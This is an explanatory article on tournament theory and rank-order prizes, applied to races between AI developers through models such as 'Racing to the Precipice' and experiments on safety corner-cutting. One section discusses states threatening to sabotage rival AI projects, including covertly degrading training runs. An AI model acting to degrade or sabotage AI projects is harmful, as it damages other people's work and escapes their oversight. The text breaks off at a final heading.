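# Tournament theory and rank-order prizes as a model of AI development races

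## How paying by rank creates effort

Tournament theory is the branch of economics that studies contests in which pay depends on rank rather than on how much each contestant produces. Economists developed it to explain salaries and promotions inside firms. Similar reasoning now appears in work on artificial intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the leading AI laboratories as contestants for a commercial prize. Tournament theory can be used to predict how hard each laboratory will push if the first to develop very powerful AI gains far more than the second.

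*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), the paper that began tournament theory, points out that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president. Nobody's skills triple in a day, so if firms paid people for what they currently produce, the two salaries should be close. The paper proposes that the president's salary is a prize. It need not match what the president now produces, because its purpose is to give everyone who might one day get the job a reason to work hard in the years before.

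A firm that can monitor effort cheaply should pay for effort, and one that can measure output cheaply can pay a piece rate, a fixed sum per unit, as many firms do with salespeople. This is harder with executives, because a chief executive's output is an effect on the profits of the whole company, and a firm can hardly try out every candidate in the top job. But it can compare candidates in lower posts, and judging which of two people did better takes less information than judging by how much. The firm can therefore use a rank-order tournament, a contest with prizes that it fixes in advance and awards by order of finish, whatever the margin.

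Not all economists accept this account of executive pay. After Lazear's death in November 2020, the Kent Clark Center, which polls academic economists, asked 79 of them whether large executive salaries are more a "prize" for reaching the top than a reflection of current contribution. Weighted by confidence, 56% agreed, 33% were uncertain and 11% disagreed. Bengt Holmström agreed but thought the salaries had more to do with market value, and Oliver Hart noted that a firm may pay a lot simply because talent is scarce. These doubts concern how many real salaries are prizes, not the algebra that shows how a prize produces effort.

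### The two-player model

Take two workers with the same abilities. Each chooses a level of effort, a, meaning costly action that raises expected output. Output is effort plus noise:

q = a + ε

The noise ε is the part of a worker's output that the worker does not choose, and it has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Lazear and Rosen had whole careers in mind, so "effort" includes skills acquired when young, and "noise" includes luck whose effects take decades to appear. Effort costs the worker C(a), and each further unit costs more than the one before; C'(a) is the cost of the next small unit. The worker with the higher output gets W1 and the other gets W2.

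Workers in this model can choose only their effort. They can't take more risk by choosing a higher σ, or sabotage their rival's output.

If P is the probability of winning, a worker who cares only about average income wants to maximize

P × W1 + (1 − P) × W2 − C(a) = W2 + P × (W1 − W2) − C(a)

The right-hand side makes it clearer that each worker is sure of at least W2 and competes for the prize spread, W1 − W2.

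To find P, let d be a worker's lead in effort, own effort minus the rival's. The worker wins if d is larger than the rival's luck minus the worker's own. So P is the probability that this luck gap falls below d. A little more effort raises P at a rate g(d), where g is the probability density of the luck gap. The worker keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

C'(a) = (W1 − W2) × g(d)

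The rival solves the same problem with a lead of −d. Since both draw their luck from the same distribution, the luck gap is as likely to favor one as the other, and g(−d) equals g(d). Both workers therefore face the same marginal return and choose the same effort, which makes d zero. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no contestant gains by changing only its own:

C'(a) = (W1 − W2) × g(0)

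The left side is the marginal cost of effort. The right side is the spread multiplied by g(0), the density at a tie, which measures how much a small gain in output raises the chance of winning when the contestants are level. When luck plays a small part, most finishes between equals are close and a little extra work often decides the winner, so g(0) is high; it falls as luck matters more. For normally distributed noise, g(0) equals 1/(2σ√π). Clemson University's lecture notes, *Rank Order Tournaments*, point out that the 1981 article misprints this formula.

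In equilibrium both people work hard, but their efforts cancel out, so luck determines the winner and each wins half the time. Neither eases off, because whoever did so alone would be less likely to win.

The level of the prizes does not appear in the condition. Adding 1,000 to both W1 and W2 makes each worker 1,000 richer whether they win or lose, so it gives them no new reason to try harder. The level matters earlier, when people decide whether to compete. They will not enter if the average prize does not cover the cost of the effort that the spread would lead them to make.

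### A worked example

Suppose effort a costs a²/2, so its marginal cost is a. Each unit of output is worth 2 to the firm, and the noise is normal with σ = 1. Effort is worth adding until the next unit costs 2, so the efficient level is 2. The firm needs to set prizes that lead workers to choose that level.

The density at a tie is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282. The condition becomes 2 = (W1 − W2) × 0.282, which gives a spread of about 7.09. Each worker produces 2 units on average, worth 4, so a firm that breaks even pays an average prize of 4. Adding and subtracting half the spread gives prizes of about 7.54 and 0.46. As a check, if one worker raises effort from 2 to 2.1, the chance of winning goes up by about 2.8 percentage points, which is worth 0.20, but the extra effort costs 0.205, so the increase isn't worthwhile.

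If σ doubles to 2 and the prizes stay the same, the density at a tie halves and effort falls from 2 to 1. The firm can restore effort to 2 by doubling the spread to about 14.18, but the break-even prizes are then 11.09 for the winner and −3.09 for the loser, so the loser has to pay the firm. This fits Lazear and Rosen's interpretation of the scheme, in which each worker in effect posts a bond and the winner takes both.

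When noise is not normal, variance is in general the wrong measure of it, because variance can rise without reducing effort. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin 2020) compares luck that clusters around zero with luck that clusters at two extremes, both running from −1 to 1. The second kind has three times the variance, yet two contestants work equally hard under either, because contestants often land at the same extreme and near-ties are just as common. Effort reliably falls when the noise spreads out everywhere, so that the distance between any two percentiles of luck grows or at least does not shrink. Doubling σ in the normal case spreads the noise in this way.

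Roman Sheremeta, in IZA World of Labor's *The pros and cons of workplace tournaments*, cites a survey of 30 contest experiments in which participants put in 72% more effort on average than theory predicts. That figure should not be applied to rank-order tournaments, the kind of contest Lazear and Rosen describe. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, discuss a lack of such excess effort in these tournaments. One explanation they offer is that people dislike the large random element and hold back.

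### Why prizes can do as well as piece rates

Under a piece rate of 2 per unit, the worker in the example would choose an effort of 2, earn 4 on average and bear a cost of effort of 2, for a net gain of 2. All of these figures are the same under the prizes. Lazear and Rosen's best-known result is that, for any risk-neutral workers (those who care only about average income), the right prizes lead to the same effort, output and expected earnings as a piece rate.

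A contest produces the efficient amount of work only if the prizes are set correctly. If the spread in the example widens to about 10.6, effort rises to 3. Each worker then produces output worth 6 at a cost of 4.5, for a net gain of only 1.5. Both are working too hard, but neither would gain by cutting back alone.

Competition among employers prevents this in the labor market. A second firm can offer a narrower spread, let its workers exert less effort, and still leave them better off, because their effort costs fall by more than their output does. Workers move there, and firms keep narrowing the spread until it reaches 7.09. According to lecture notes from Clemson University, an employer with no competitors would pick the same spread, because it too has to compensate workers for their effort or they won't take part, but it would keep the surplus. So efficiency seems to require someone who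 both chooses the spread and bears the cost of excessive effort, and there may be no one in that position in AI.

### Too little luck

Less noise does not always mean more effort. Lazear and Rosen warn in a footnote that "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." In the example, cutting σ to 0.25 shrinks the spread needed for an effort of 2 to about 1.77, and the break-even prizes become 4.89 and 3.11. A worker who matches the rival's effort still nets 2, but a worker who makes no effort will almost certainly collect the losing prize of 3.11 and bear no cost. If one worker gives up, the other can win with much less effort. Once the other relaxes, the first gains by trying again and narrowly beating them, so no pair of definite effort levels is stable.

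In an even contest with a given spread between prizes, effort rises as luck matters less, but only up to a point. Beyond that point there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which each contestant settles on a single level of effort and does not randomize. Drugov and Ryvkin, drawing on an analysis by Morgan, Tumlinson and Vardy, note that contestants then drop out and effort falls.

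### Shocks that hit everyone

If prizes and piece rates work equally well for risk-neutral workers, the better choice is whichever costs less to run, which depends on whether rank or individual output is cheaper to measure. Most people are risk-averse, however, and would give up some average income for a steadier one, so the better choice for them also depends on the source of the noise in measured output.

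*A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) studies an employer with several risk-averse workers. Each worker's output depends on effort, private luck, and a shock common to all of them. The paper's example is a group of salespeople in one region, whose sales all depend partly on regional conditions that head office cannot see. The employer can use a tournament or individual contracts, in which pay depends only on a worker's own output.

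Without a common shock, the best individual contracts outperform the best tournament, because tying a worker's pay to a rival's unrelated luck only makes that pay riskier. If the common shock varies widely enough, the tournament is better. A bad year in the region, for example, lowers everyone's sales by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, so workers paid by rank don't bear that risk. For any given common shock, the tournament is also better than individual contracts if the group is large enough, and as the group grows, the employer does about as well as one who can observe the shock directly.

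Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta report experiments by Wu, Roe and others in which tournaments drew more effort than piece rates or fixed performance contracts when there were common shocks.

### Unequal contestants

Everything so far assumes the contestants are equally able. If one is stronger, that contestant leads by some margin even when both make their best effort, and a little more work by either is less likely to change the result. In the equation, the density at that margin replaces g(0). This density is lower when the noise is normally distributed, so a given prize spread produces less effort from both. Sheremeta's review for IZA World of Labor describes a "discouragement effect" among weaker contestants in both field and laboratory studies. Average golfers, for instance, played worse in tournaments that included Tiger Woods in his prime.

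Lazear and Rosen's remedy is to give the weaker contestant a handicap, a head start in measured output, equal to half the gap in ability. A handicap equal to the whole gap would make the contest even, but the stronger contestant would not accept it. Suppose, with output still worth 2 per unit, that the strong worker's efficient output is 2.4 and the weak worker's is 2. Against an equal, the strong worker would earn 4.8 on average. In a mixed contest with the full handicap of 0.4, each wins half the time and expects 4.4, the average value of what the two produce, so the strong worker would rather compete elsewhere. With no handicap, the strong worker expects about 5.2, and the weak worker would rather leave. With a handicap of 0.2, each expects about what they would earn against an equal, so both are willing to compete. The strong worker is still more likely to win, which compensates for contributing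 more to the total output.

This requires everyone to know how strong each worker is. Lazear and Rosen found that when only the workers know, they do not sort themselves into suitable contests. Weaker workers prefer to enter the stronger workers' league because its average prize is higher. The resulting mixed contests generally lead one type to work too much and the other too little. Firms must then use credentials and past performance to decide who may compete.

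## Risk-taking and sabotage when only rank is paid

Workers in Lazear and Rosen's model can respond to a prize only by working harder. Real contestants have other ways of coming first, and three of them are easy to confuse. Variance-seeking means choosing a more uncertain result to improve the chance of finishing first, even if expected output falls. Corner-cutting means giving up safety precautions to go faster, which raises the chance of disaster. Sabotage means spending effort or resources to lower a rival's output instead of raising one's own.

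A racing driver can seek variance by fitting rain tires under a clear sky because everyone else has dry ones, cut corners by skipping a brake check to save time, or commit sabotage by forcing a rival off the track. These choices appeal to different drivers. The leader has no reason to gamble on the weather, but might still gain by skipping the brake check.

This material comes from papers published after the 1981 article. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) examines sabotage, and *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) contains the central result on risk-taking.

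### Gambling from behind

Suppose a contestant expects to finish one unit of output behind a rival, and the difference between their results is normally distributed around that gap with a standard deviation of 1. The trailing contestant then wins about 16% of the time. A riskier plan that raises the standard deviation to 2 increases the chance of winning to 31%. If the plan also reduces the contestant's expected output by 0.2 units, the chance is still 27%. The gamble improves the trailing contestant's chance of winning as long as it reduces expected output by less than one unit.

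A risk-neutral worker on a piece rate would refuse the same gamble because it lowers average pay. Under rank-order prizes, losing by five units is no worse than losing by one, so a contestant who will probably lose is hardly hurt by a bad result. The rival's gamble cuts the leader's chance of winning from 84% to 69%, so the leader would prefer a contest with less randomness.

Hvide found that evenly matched contestants have a reason to take more risk even though it leaves each one's chance of winning at one half. In this version of the Lazear-Rosen tournament, contestants choose how widely their output varies as well as how hard they work, and in the only equilibrium they take excessive risk and make little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that more luck makes differences in effort matter less, so both players can work less.

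The worked example in the previous section shows how this happens. With a prize spread of 7.09 and noise of σ = 1, each worker exerts an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, and wins half the time. If one worker raises σ to 2 before both choose their efforts, each exerts only about 1.26, at a cost of 0.8, and still wins half the time. If the other worker also raises σ to 2, effort falls to 1 and its cost to 0.5. Each worker therefore gains by adding risk, whatever the other does. When both do, the firm pays the same prizes for half the output.

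The argument holds only if contestants have roughly equal ability and taking risks has little or no drawback in itself. It also depends on what contestants believe about their relative ability. Two overconfident players may each think they are the favorite and so choose less risk, as a real favorite would.

Experiments give the theory partial support. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reviews the evidence and describes a 2010 experiment by Petra Nieken in which people worked less when there was more noise, as predicted, but did not choose the highest risk available. The evidence on whether trailing contestants take more risk is also mixed. One study found that mutual fund managers who were behind the industry average at mid-year made their portfolios riskier, while another found that the leading managers took more risk.

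Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output, so an extreme result can't win it. A less drastic remedy is to spread the prize money over more ranks. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) studies players who each watch a randomly moving score, decide when to stop, and go bankrupt if the score reaches zero. If scores tend to drift downward, continuing lowers a player's average result, but players continue anyway when only the top score wins a prize. More equal prizes make them stop sooner, which raises the average result.

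That remedy is right only for someone who cares about the average. Nutz and Zhang also found that an organizer who wants the best possible winning score, such as a firm that will build only one of the submitted designs, should always give the whole prize to the winner. Greater variance produces better winners as well as worse losers, so the case for discouraging it is strongest when other people have to live with the losers' results.

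### Sabotage and the case for more equal pay

Personnel managers often defend narrow pay differences as a way to prevent conflict among workers. Lazear's economic argument for this view is that when pay depends on relative performance, narrower differences reduce uncooperative behavior, so some pay compression is efficient.

The logic takes one change to the two-player model. Each worker's output is now

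q = a − s + ε

where a is the worker's own effort and s is the rival's sabotage. A unit of sabotage improves a worker's relative position exactly as much as a unit of effort does, so each worker increases both until their marginal costs equal the same return. If K'(s) is the marginal cost of sabotage, the equilibrium condition is

C'(a) = K'(s) = (W1 − W2) × g(0)

A wider prize spread therefore raises effort and sabotage together.

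If the marginal cost of sabotage s in the worked example is 3s, and that of effort a is a, then at the old spread of 7.09 each worker exerts an effort of 2 and destroys 0.67 units of the rival's output. Output per worker is then 1.33, worth 2.67 to the firm, but the effort and sabotage also cost 2.67, so the contest creates no net value. At half the spread, effort is 1, sabotage is 0.33, and each worker contributes a net gain of 0.67, the most that any spread can achieve here. If sabotage cost no more than effort, no positive spread would be worth offering.

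Sabotage is hard to study in real workplaces because people hide it. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment with 336 students in groups of four. In the main version, one student acted as the employer and chose the prizes, and the other three competed for a single winner's prize over 30 rounds. Competitors could buy effort, which raised their own output, and sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals.

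Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread, though less steeply than theory predicts. For each extra point of spread, effort rose by 0.11 units instead of the predicted 0.29, and sabotage by 0.04 instead of 0.08. At the widest spread, competitors put in about 21 more units of effort and 8 more units of sabotage than under equal pay. Since each unit of sabotage hit two rivals, the extra sabotage offset about 16 of the 21 extra units of effort. The remaining gain in output was not statistically significant.

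Other versions of the experiment changed the setting but kept the costs and prizes the same. Competitors sabotaged less when the instructions described a workplace and called the activity "sabotage" instead of using neutral labels. When all four players could send each other messages, average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 4.4, and employers offered equal pay in 60% of rounds, up from 29%. The effects of communication on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, which suggests they depended on players expecting to play together again.

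### Prize money and accidents in motor racing

In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) looked for both harder racing and more danger in 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. They measured the prize spread as the gap between the average winnings of the top 20 finishers and those of everyone else, which was $11,400 in a typical race.

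Drivers performed better where the spread was wider. Each extra $1,000 of spread was associated with finishing about 1.1 places higher, after adjusting for the speed of the race. Nearly all of this gain came from races with below-average spreads, where it was 4.8 places per $1,000. In races with above-average spreads, the gain was less than 0.1 places and not statistically significant.

Drivers cannot all move up the finishing order at once, so much of the improvement probably reflects the adjustment for speed, and speed also depends on the track. Becker and Huselid controlled for lap length. They also checked a smaller set of races from another series, IMSA, for which they could calculate each team's average speed. In those races, an extra $1,000 of prize spread was associated with an increase of about 1.9 miles per hour, compared with an average speed of 65.

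Becker and Huselid measured danger by counting caution laps, which drivers must run slowly and without passing while crews clear debris from the track. Across all the races, the number of caution laps had almost no relationship with the spread. A pattern appeared only when they split the races at a spread of about $14,200, one standard deviation above the average. Each extra $1,000 of spread was associated with about five fewer caution laps below that level and about 4.5 more above it, an increase of over 10% on the average race.

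This is thin evidence that very large prizes make people reckless. The increase rests on at most three races, the only ones with spreads above $13,000. It also shrinks considerably if the analysis includes the Daytona race, which Becker and Huselid left out because its purse was so much larger. At ordinary spreads, bigger prizes were associated with safer racing. A count of caution laps also cannot distinguish drivers who gambled from those who cut corners or bumped a rival.

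### Experiments on corner-cutting

Brookins and colleagues tested a mild form of corner-cutting, in which the penalty was only a wrong answer. Participants had to guess whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. Turning cards over made a guess safer but left fewer resources for later guesses. Rank-based pay could lead to more checking than pay for individual results when participants knew nothing about their competitors, but it led to less when they could see both how much others checked and how well they scored.

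In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people to play rival companies in a technology race. The main analysis included 338 of the 471 participants recruited online. In each round, each member of a pair chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

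Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Each Unsafe choice raised the risk that a winner would lose everything. That risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose it half the time.

Because any lead was enough to win the whole prize, cutting corners even once could greatly raise a player's expected score. In a nine-round race in which both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one player chooses Unsafe just once and the rival never responds, the player who chose Unsafe wins the full prize. Even in the 90% group, the risk of losing it is only 10%, so that player can expect about 99 points.

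From the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Those who preferred riskier options in a separate choice among gambles, which measured their attitudes to risk, were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90%, and that attitudes to risk would help explain who chose it.

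The group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and how players were paired.

The paper's main findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed. The clearest is that players tended to match their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, depending on the regression. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, they were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the matching may therefore come from pairs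 in which both players were already inclined to take risks.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest regressions that include race position, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Players who were further behind were more likely to choose it only when the regression lets the effect of position depend on both players' moves in the previous round, and then mainly after both had chosen Safe. That result is significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.11), and the estimate changes sign after a player's own Unsafe move. The game puts only winners at risk from their own shortcuts, so it does not test how people behave when their shortcuts endanger others.

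Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. When the researchers tested another model on the rules, it recalled them almost perfectly but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, so a model's choices in such a game may not reflect any real strategy.

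### Threats of sabotage between AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give sabotage a different role in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they see the threat of it as a restraint on AI races. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A summary of the proposal, *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, lists methods ranging from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging the equipment it needs.

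Sabotage within a firm is wasteful because the employer loses whatever output one worker destroys. But if an AI disaster would hit everyone, a reckless project endangers its rivals and bystanders, so slowing it could make everyone safer, provided its developers use the extra time for precautions. A credible threat of sabotage might slow developers without an attack. They hurry because a small lead improves their chance of winning the prize, and a lead would be worth less if rivals would disable any project that pulled too far ahead.

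Under the same theory, an attack on the leader could backfire. It makes the race closer, and contestants generally work hardest when they are nearly level. If the attack drops the leader into second place, that project has a trailing contestant's reason to take bigger risks, and it may also skip safety tests to recover lost time.

A state that fears losing has reason to attack whichever rival is ahead, even if that rival is the most careful, and it can justify the attack as a way to prevent disaster. Developers who expect attacks will also spend money on hiding and protecting their work, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether that work is safe.

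Deterrence also requires each state to know how advanced its rivals are and what would provoke them to attack. A mistake about either could lead to an attack on an ordinary project, and then to retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case, and they rely on measures to stabilize the standoff. Even if such threats are likely, they would reduce the danger only if states responded by slowing down rather than racing in secret.

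## "Racing to the Precipice" read as a tournament

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model of corner-cutting that much of the later work on AI races builds on. The paper began as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal published it in 2016. None of the report's seven references is about tournaments. Later readers, including Gan, connected the model to economists' contests. Its algebra is very close to Lazear and Rosen's, but it describes something different.

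### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and K, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect the risk, because their AIs never run.

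A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe AI no better than a disaster.

The capability range, K, measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. If K is 10, that rarely changes who wins, but if K is 0.1, it nearly always does.

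Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium. They suggest that real teams might reach it step by step, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

### When no team knows its own capability

In the simplest case, teams know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

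Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/K. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings it se. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

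(se) × (1/K) = 1/n

This gives a safety level of s = K/(en), or complete safety if K is at least en. When K = 2 and e = 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If there are only two teams, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

### The match with Lazear and Rosen

Lazear and Rosen's condition for effort, (W1 − W2) × g(0) = C'(a), has the same form. The prize spread corresponds to se, the difference between winning and letting a rival win, the density at a tie to 1/K, and the marginal cost to 1/n.

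With two teams, 1/K equals the density at a tie in Lazear and Rosen's model when each worker's luck is spread evenly over a range of width K. A team that doesn't know its capability is in the same position as a worker who can't foresee their luck. A wider K therefore discourages corner-cutting for the same reason that more noise discourages work. This effect reduces an employer's output but makes the AI race safer.

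The "effort" in this race is corner-cutting, which produces nothing of value because the model attaches no benefit to getting AI sooner. If every team took full precautions, the same team would win and there would be no disaster. An employer wants some prize spread because nobody works without one, but the best spread in this race is zero. Corner-cutting also differs from variance-seeking because it raises a team's score for certain, and the risk of disaster comes only after the team has won.

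Another difference is that a worker bears the burden of effort whether or not they win the promotion, while a team that cuts corners gives up nothing by it if it loses the race. A team with more rivals is less likely to win and so expects to give up less by cutting corners, which is why s falls as n rises.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalizes the two-team model and also lets the loser's precautions affect the risk, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests. This makes the race more dangerous. If both teams' precautions count equally and the higher score always wins, the paper's formula gives a 50% chance of disaster in the two-team race that was safe above. Half the benefit of a team's precautions now comes from making its rival's victory safe, which the team doesn't value at e = 1.

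Finally, the employer in Lazear and Rosen's model fixes the prizes in advance, but in the race the spread se shrinks as teams reduce safety. Winning is worth less when it will probably lead to disaster, and this stops teams from abandoning safety altogether unless K is zero.

Changing enmity comes closest to a practical way of changing this spread. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and starting joint projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity has two sources, existing rivalry and the harm that losing would do to a state's security. Building trust addresses the rivalry more directly than the security harm. Armstrong and colleagues think K is harder to change because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research toward approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

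### Private and public information

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Its equilibrium safety level is

s = c / (1 + e(n − 1))

or 1 if that is lower. Strong teams are more careful, because they will probably win anyway and a disaster would cost them the prize. Weak teams make up for their weakness by cutting corners.

At e = 1, a team faces the same problem as a bidder in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The team's capability corresponds to the item's value to the bidder, its score to the bid, and its safety level to the winner's profit. A bidder facing one rival bids half the item's value and keeps the other half, so a team facing one rival chooses a safety level of half its capability, up to the limit of 1.

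In the public-information case, everyone knows every team's capability. Suppose the strongest team leads the second by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by choosing safety just below s − Δ, which would leave it with a prize worth about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only when s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The leader always wins, but a narrow lead is very dangerous. At e = 1, a team ahead by 0.1 takes a 90% risk of disaster.

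Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. Writing A for 1 + e(n − 1), the formulas are:

- No information: 1 − K/(en) if K is below en, and otherwise 0.
- Private information: 1 − nK/((n + 1)A) if K is below A, and otherwise Aⁿ/((n + 1)Kⁿ).
- Public information: 1 − K/(e(n + 1)) if K is below e. Otherwise, add (K − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)Kⁿ) to that figure.

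For K = 2 they give these results:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With two teams, most of the danger appears as soon as each team learns its own capability, because weak teams then know they are weak. With five teams, the race is already so dangerous that information adds little risk. Halving enmity in the two-team race lowers the risk by a little under half when teams have private or public information.

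### Why more teams can sometimes lower the risk

Extra teams increase the risk under public information, and also under no information unless the race stays completely safe. Under private information, the effect depends on K. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% at K = 2, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% at K = 5.

More rivals make each team less careful. With two teams, only those with a capability below 1.5 cut corners, but with five teams, all those below 3 do. However, the winner also tends to be more capable, because it is the best of five teams instead of two. At K = 5, the best of two teams falls below 1.5 about 9% of the time, and the best of five falls below 3 about 8% of the time. When the best of five falls below 3, it is usually close to 3 and so cuts only a few corners. Its average risk in those cases is 17%, compared with 33% for the best of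 two when it falls below 1.5.

This is a weak argument for having more developers. In this example, extra teams help only when K is above about 3.8, where the risk is already near 5% or lower. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge. They add that splitting a team would work only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### Does information make the race more dangerous?

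The paper's most surprising claim is that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Its formulas support only part of this, because having no information is always safest but private information is not always safer than public. With two teams, e = 0.5 and K = 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception for races with low enmity and a narrow capability range.

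Learning a rival's capability can lead a team to take more risk or less. In the two-team race with K = 2 and e = 1, suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one assumes it is probably well ahead and takes a 5% risk. If both capabilities are public, it takes a 90% risk to stay in front. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1. With private information, the stronger team takes a 40% risk because it fears a better rival. With public information, it sees that its rival is too far behind to catch up and takes no risk. Whether making capabilities public helps therefore depends on how common near-ties are and how recklessly teams behave in them.

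That recklessness depends on an assumption in the 2013 model, that the team with the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop it. In their version, a team's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is its own score minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of pure luck. At m = 6 a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and at m = 20 it wins 88% of the time. As m grows without limit, the original model returns.

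The tournament condition shows why this matters when teams are nearly tied. If two teams know they are equally capable, the density at a tie is m/4, the spread is se, and the marginal cost of cutting safety is 1/2. Each team therefore chooses s = 2/(em), up to the limit of 1. With e = 0.9, s is 1 (complete safety) at m = 2, 0.37 at m = 6, and 0.11 at m = 20. In the original model, equally capable teams take no precautions.

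Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the overall risk for K = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. Having no information is no riskier than having private information at any level of decisiveness. The claim that learning about rivals adds danger therefore holds only if the race is fairly decisive and enmity is high. The threshold of 6 is specific to these settings. At the same settings, the 2013 formulas, which assume unlimited decisiveness, give almost identical risks of about 49% for private and public information.

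The decisiveness of a real race is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a research program and to rise as the route becomes clear. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, Soviet and German scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed. The United States greatly increased its funding and later went ahead with the first test despite some scientists' worries that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but the world war alone could explain both the secrecy and the haste.

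"Racing to the Precipice" illustrates the two effects of information with the Cold War. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close competitor, and the United States sped up its satellite program. In the missile race, secrecy made the competition worse. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. The missile case fits the model less well, because the Americans had been misled about their rival, while teams in the model are uncertain but not systematically wrong.

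From this, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer near the end. But each team in their model chooses only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which firms can respond to each other, and finds that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

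### Preferring a rival's safe success

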